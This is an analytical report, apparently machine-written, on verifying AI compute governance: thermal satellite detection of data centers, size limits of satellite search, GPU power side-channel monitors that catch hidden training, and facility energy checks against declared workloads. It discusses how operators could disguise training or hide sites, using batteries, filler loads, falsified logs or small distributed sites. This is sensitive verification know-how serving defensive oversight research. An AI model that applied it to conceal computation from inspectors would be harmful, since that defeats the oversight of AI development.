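In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published an image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said that heat on the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is plausible, since equipment warms up under load, but the announcement gave no megawatt figures or operating records to check the image against. It also described the activity as "near-real-time", although the image came from HotSat-1, which had been out of service for two years. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the satellite took the image before its camera failed.

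The archive from that mission is small. ESA lists 438 collections and offers brightness temperatures only for selected scenes and on request. The standard product is a picture, which can show that one chiller is warmer than its neighbor, but an inspector can't use it to calculate how much warmer.

A replacement satellite, HotSat-2, is now working. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images in May, all of energy sites. One shows a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first fuel from domestic crude. Detecting when a data center starts up is a similar task, and probably the one best suited to thermal images.

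SynMax, another monitoring company, uses thermal images from drones to confirm which cooling units are running at a Stargate site, one of the data centers built for OpenAI. Epoch AI sometimes uses them to tell when a site has begun operating. But a state with something to hide can refuse drones access to its airspace.

### The dispute over "data heat islands"

In *The data heat island effect*, the largest infrared study of data centers, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used much coarser pixels and made a much stronger claim. They combined NASA's surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid, with the locations of 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. After removing seasonal effects, they compared the temperature at each site when the data center opened with the average over the preceding months or years. The temperature rose by 2.07 °C on average, and by between 0.3 and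 9.1 °C at individual sites. Temperatures rose by an average of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers from the data centers.

New roofs and paving also raise the surface temperature, and Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with other new buildings, so the warming they found may not come from waste heat. If it does, anyone could use free satellite data to tell when a data center started work.

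Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, calculates that changing the land surface can warm a pixel far more than waste heat does. One pixel covers 250,000 square meters. If a tenth of it changes from grass to roofs and parking lots that are 20 °C hotter in the sun, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2 °C, even with no computers running. Spread over a circle 1.6 kilometers in radius, 100 megawatts of waste heat comes to about 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square meter, even if all the heat reached it, and Masley estimates that only 2 to 5 percent would. On that estimate, waste heat explains 1 to 3 percent of the observed rise.

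Judge (2026), writing for the Uptime Institute, a data center industry body, reached the same conclusion in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* and added that most of the sites were much smaller, around 10 to 20 megawatts. Applying Masley's method to a 15-megawatt site within a single pixel of 250,000 square meters gives 60 watts per square meter. If 5 percent of that heat reached the ground, the ground would warm by about a quarter of a degree, roughly an eighth of the reported average.

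The temperature jumps in the month a site opens, even though construction spreads over many months, and Masley admits to having no good explanation. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill a new building with servers gradually. The opening dates in the database may be unreliable. Comparing these sites with new warehouses, or with data centers that stood empty after completion, would help identify the cause.

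Waste heat warms the surroundings somewhat. The Arizona State researchers drove temperature sensors around the Phoenix sites and nearby neighborhoods between June and October 2025, and found the air up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. They measured air temperature near the ground close to large sites, which satellite data with 500-meter pixels does not capture. For now, this coarse satellite data is poor evidence that a data center is running, and it doesn't show what the data center is computing.

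### Why small sites escape

All of this assumes that the inspector knows where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data center that a satellite search can find at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 GPUs. They relied on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

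The test had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that it rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their main support for it is the cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as sites get smaller:

| Size of site | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of smaller ones, have a cooling tower |
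| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data center can fit into 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual. But even a large data center can be hard to spot. The Amazon design without obvious outdoor fans can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which probably puts it well above 10 megawatts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI also uses permits, news reports and company statements to guide its search, yet it estimates that its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database is not meant to include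 every small site, so the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden.

The limit is high compared with what a forbidden run might need. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in 58 days at peak speed, or in about four months at half that speed. Newer chips would need less power for the same work. An operator could also divide a run among several sites too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run might be spread across sites with about 5,000 chips each. Partly for this reason, they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

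A site can be even larger if its operator deliberately conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect the upper end to be difficult to hide.

### Whether heat can show training

A series of thermal images could show that a site's cooling equipment stays warm night after night, which fits a long training run. But a busy inference site or a bitcoin mine like the one in Rockdale could look the same, just as either can have a flat electricity load.

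HotSat-1's images are unlikely to show the daily rhythm of inference because the satellite passed at the wrong times. It crossed any given place at around 12:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m., whereas the load in Li's reconstruction of Alibaba's fleet was lowest at 6 a.m. and highest at 5 p.m. The change would also be too small to measure. If exhaust air leaves 10 °C above its surroundings and the fans run at constant speed, a 6 percent change in heat alters that difference by 0.6 °C, well below the 2 °C that the camera can resolve. A 30 percent change would alter it by 3 °C, but many cooling systems slow their fans when the load drops, which keeps the exhaust temperature up.

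Interruptions are just as hard to detect. The 32,768-GPU run in the earlier example is stopped about 4 percent of the time. Of 90 clear images taken on successive nights, three or four would coincide with a stop, and the equipment might not have cooled much by then. The inspector would see slightly less heat on a few nights and could not tell whether a failed chip or a change in the wind had caused it.

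No published study appears to have distinguished training from inference by observing a data center's heat from outside. Even with a power meter, which is faster and more precise than a thermal satellite, an observer often cannot tell the two apart.

Thermal images are better for challenging an operator's claim that a site is switched off. If they showed rows of warm chillers at a supposedly idle data center, an inspector could ask for an explanation without estimating how many megawatts the site was using. Cold chillers are weaker evidence that a site is off, especially if it could be using its cooling towers instead.

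## Checking a site's load against its declared work

An inspector who finds warm chillers at a supposedly idle data center has found a mismatch without knowing what the chips were computing. The same approach can work at a busy site if the inspector knows what load the declared work should produce. The inspector can then compare the readings with that load without deciding whether they look like training.

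### Recording a baseline

Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach because they doubted that one country could build a training detector on its own chips and use it on another country's. The other country might use different models, software or even chips, and it could slow its training to make it look like inference.

With a baseline, an operator hiding training would have to make it resemble one specific workload, not just make it look unlike training. To set the baseline, the operator runs its most common permitted work, such as inference with one model on 128 chips, while an inspector reads the code and records power draw, network activity or both. The inspector then gives up access to the code but leaves the instruments in place, and later readings have to stay close to the recording.

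This check requires access to the code, which a government may guard as closely as its military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. They expect power draw to depend very little on what users ask about, so the operator could answer harmless questions during the recording. But the inspectors would have to come back whenever the operator introduced a new kind of workload. They would also need to confirm that the code they read is the code running on the chips, and it is unclear how much access that would take. Baker and colleagues considered running the declared work on the inspector's own hardware instead, in which case the recording would also have to be valid for the operator's chips.

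### The H200 experiment

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a baseline check on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. Kimpson had found no earlier experiment of this kind that used external sensors. A probe clamped around the GPU's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights, and its declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

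Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture how the current fluctuates but not how large it is. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest only to declared work and used it to score how unusual each new window was. This model repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a window from the rest, which is fewer for unusual windows. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows in a separate set of declared recordings would exceed it. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

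The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had been given no examples. On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

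The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during the roughly 28 minutes when the GPU was generating tokens, but that is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 monitored GPUs, so inspectors would have to look for many GPUs raising alarms together.

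An alarm in this system indicates undeclared work, which may not be AI training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. An alarm can therefore only start an inquiry, and the operator may have an innocent explanation. If the baseline is incomplete or corrupted, the check can also fail silently, missing hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work.

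Baselines may not stay valid for long. In a side test, Kimpson built baselines from about four minutes of token generation on one day. They flagged 29 percent of the token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. The main baseline covered several days and did much better. An operator that serves dozens of models would need recordings of all of them, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long declaration.

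### Two classifiers that look for training

Two other experiments in 2026 took the more usual approach of teaching a classifier to recognize training from labeled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also clamped a probe around the supply of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the brief, deep dip in power caused by updating the weights, which mostly keeps the GPU's memory busy.

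In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in GPU counters once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. It labeled about 3 percent of non-training runs as training. The result holds only if the operator can't alter the counters, and preventing that would require new hardware protections.

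Both classifiers did worse against some disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the four disguises they tried, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth until they added a rule that checks for the weight update. Rahman and Tajdari report 43 to 87 percent on their hardest cases.

These figures do not show which approach is better, because each experiment used different workloads and disguises. One comparison, however, favors recording a baseline on the monitored chip. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on the new H200 recordings. One labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 percent of windows but missed one hidden training run completely. An inspector who brought in either classifier from outside could not have known which error to expect.

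### Why chip-level accuracy does not carry over

All three experiments read signals at the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, while Kimpson and colleagues expect a practical meter at a rack or facility input to take about ten readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well at about 39,000 readings a second, 1/256 of the original rate, but that is still far faster than such a meter. Rahman and Tajdari's counters are slow enough to compare with a facility meter, but they provide nine readings for every GPU, whereas a facility meter provides one number for thousands of GPUs and everything else on the same supply.

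Smoothing removes the fluctuations in current that the 25 numbers in Kimpson's test describe. The average current survives smoothing, but the test leaves it out. A battery in the rack would not change the readings from a probe on the GPU's own cable, but filler would, so the inspector would have to record each declared workload with the filler switched on.

A check based on smoothed facility readings therefore needs a different kind of baseline. The inspector could record each hour's average power, number of requests and number of active servers, and use these records to learn how much power a given amount of declared work should take. The chip-level experiments provide little evidence of how well that would work.

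### A site that draws 100 megawatts

Suppose a site's IT equipment draws a constant 100 megawatts. The operator declares only inference, and the baseline suggests that this inference needs 30 megawatts at night and 70 by day, following a smooth wave. The unexplained load is

U(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is the measured IT power and D is the power the declared work should need.

| | Night (MW) | Day (MW) | Average (MW) | Energy per day (MWh) |
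|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured IT power | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Declared inference | 30 | 70 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Unexplained load | 70 | 30 | 50 | 1,200 |

At the B200's measured 8-bit efficiency, 1,200 megawatt-hours a day would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in eight days.

The unexplained load is highest when demand is lowest because it is the difference between a constant total and a varying demand, so the pattern is not suspicious in itself. But it does limit what the unexplained load could be. A hidden training run that drew a steady 50 megawatts would push the site's total to 80 megawatts at night and 120 by day. To keep the total at 100, the operator would need either work that grows at night and shrinks by day, or a steady load combined with a battery.

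That battery would need to hold about 153 megawatt-hours to flatten a swing of 20 megawatts either side of the average, which is less than the battery at the Nucor steel mill holds. It could hide the daily rhythm, but it could not remove the 1,200-megawatt-hour gap. Even the 1,600-megawatt-hour battery planned near Cheyenne would fill up in 32 hours if it absorbed 50 megawatts continuously. If a battery lost a tenth of the energy that passed through it, flattening the swing would lose about 15 megawatt-hours a day, just over 1 percent of the gap.

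Idle machines could also account for about 10 of the 50 megawatts, if the hardware that inference doesn't need stays switched on and draws a fifth of its full power. Other work or deliberate waste must then account for the remaining 40 megawatts, or about 960 megawatt-hours a day.

This conclusion depends on how well the inspector can predict the declared load. A prediction error could explain the whole gap only if the declared inference used twice as much energy as the baseline suggests. A 10 percent error is much more plausible and would amount to 5 megawatts. Over 90 days, that is 10.8 gigawatt-hours, slightly more energy than B200 chips need to perform 10²⁶ operations. The check should therefore detect hidden work as large as the declared work, but could easily miss hidden work a tenth of that size.

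Errors of 10 percent could arise if users start sending longer prompts or the operator updates its model or software. Request counts alone can also be misleading, since the server tested in Colorado drew almost the same power at 25 requests a second as at higher rates. In that range, knowing how many servers were active would help more.

### Testing the operator's explanations

The operator would presumably offer an explanation for the missing 1,200 megawatt-hours, and the inspector could ask for records that test it.

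| Explanation | Records to check | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| More user requests than declared | Request logs, compared with network traffic in and out of the site | The requests are real and the logs are complete |
| Batch inference at night | Saved inputs and outputs, with samples re-run on trusted chips; traffic between groups of GPUs | The work is repeatable, and the inspector monitors every link |
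| Permitted training | Checkpoints, code and data, with parts of the run repeated | The operator can't fabricate a run that passes |
| Filler | The software and its settings, and a test with the filler off | The inspector sees the software that really runs |
| Storage | Charge and discharge logs, and a meter on the battery | The inspector knows about every battery |
| Scientific computing or other non-AI work | Job records and samples of the results | A way to check that kind of work exists |

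Extra user requests could explain the gap only if they arrived mostly at night, which would be odd unless the site serves another time zone. The operator can also easily alter request logs. A network tap on the site's outside connection provides a separate count, but the operator could inflate that count by sending requests to itself from elsewhere. Re-running a sample of requests would show whether the answers came from the declared model.

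Network traffic inside the building could help distinguish batch inference from training. For a group of 128 GPUs, Scher and Thiergart estimate that text inference needs to move about 85 kilobytes a second in or out, while ordinary training of a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much. Methods designed for training over slow connections might reduce training's requirement to 13 megabytes a second, still about 150 times the figure for inference. An inspector could measure this traffic without reading its contents. But inference with images or video moves much more data than inference with text, and reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating text, with little traffic between groups. Baker and colleagues add that tapping every connection between chips would require redesigned hardware.

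Re-running samples gives stronger evidence, and it doesn't take many. If a share f of the jobs in the operator's records never ran, and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false job is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the jobs are false, 44 samples give a 99 percent chance of including at least one false job, and if half are false, seven samples are enough. The operator must hand over a fixed record before the inspector chooses the samples. Otherwise, the operator could produce convincing results only for the jobs it knows the inspector will check. The inspector must also be able to recognize a false job when re-running it.

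Repeating a computation exactly is hard because small rounding differences can change a model's output. Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference repeatable by saving the random seeds, keeping the same requests together in each batch and using integer arithmetic. They note that an operator might be able to fake training results that pass a simple re-run, so the inspector would need further tests.

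A successful re-run shows that the claimed result is genuine, but not that the job ran at this site or on the day in question, so the inspector also has to check that the operator has not counted the same job twice. Each re-run also gives an estimate of the job's energy use, and the inspector can add up these estimates and compare the total with the gap. Both steps are necessary because Kimpson and colleagues found that the same energy reading could hide a large amount of computing.

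Burning 1,200 megawatt-hours a day on filler would cost $120,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $44 million a year. Operators use filler to cover pauses in synchronized training, so a site that only does inference has little obvious reason to burn 70 megawatts of it all night. The inspector could ask the operator to switch the filler off for an hour at night, and the load should then fall to roughly 30 megawatts. Passing that test would show that the operator can interrupt the load, but the load could still be training, because a training run can also pause for an hour.

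An operator might also try to close the gap by declaring more inference than it ran. The inspector therefore has to sample the declared inference as well as the explanations for the remainder. Otherwise, the operator could account for the whole gap by falsely declaring 100 megawatts of inference.

### When readings agree

A site's power meter, monthly energy total and heat sensors all measure the same energy. The total is calculated from the power readings, and the heat is that energy leaving the chips. If all three show that the site uses 100 megawatts, the match isn't evidence of what the site is doing, because the readings would match whether the chips were training, answering requests or multiplying zeros.

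In terms of likelihood ratios, the combined evidence from electricity and heat is

LR(electricity and heat) = LR(electricity) × P(heat | electricity, training) / P(heat | electricity, permitted work)

Once the inspector knows the electricity reading and has ruled out storage, the heat reading is about equally predictable in both cases, so the last fraction is close to 1. Counting a flat load's illustrative ratio of 1.5 three times would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 27 percent, when the evidence supports only 14 percent.

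Checking that the electricity and heat readings agree can still help detect tampered meters and hidden generators. A heat sensor on the racks' cooling loop could also show whether the operator was relying on a battery. In the example with a steady 50-megawatt training run, a battery would keep the electricity reading flat, but the chips' heat would swing between about 80 megawatts at night and 120 by day. Flexible work or filler would keep both readings flat.

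The records in the table can also depend on one another. If the operator's staff produce both the request logs and the battery logs, they can falsify both to match. A network tap and a re-run on the inspector's own chips are more valuable together because defeating one does not automatically defeat the other. Baker and colleagues group power and temperature sensors in one of their six verification layers and use the other five for largely independent evidence.

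### No trial at a real facility

Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a slow check at a working data center. Kimpson monitored one GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated their facility readings, and say the multi-GPU study they plan needs equipment that is not yet available. Earlier researchers identified jobs on supercomputers from their power use, but assumed the operator had nothing to hide.

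A first trial could run at a site with a willing operator. The researchers would need several months of hourly IT power, request counts, server counts and battery records. A separate team could add undeclared jobs on days unknown to the analysts. Even before any jobs were added, the researchers could use the records to measure how accurately declared work predicts a site's power. If the error at the example site were 2 percent instead of 10, hidden work would have to fit within 1 megawatt, or 2.2 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. That much energy is far too little for 10²⁶ operations on B200 chips, but just enough on Rubin chips at their listed 4-bit efficiency.
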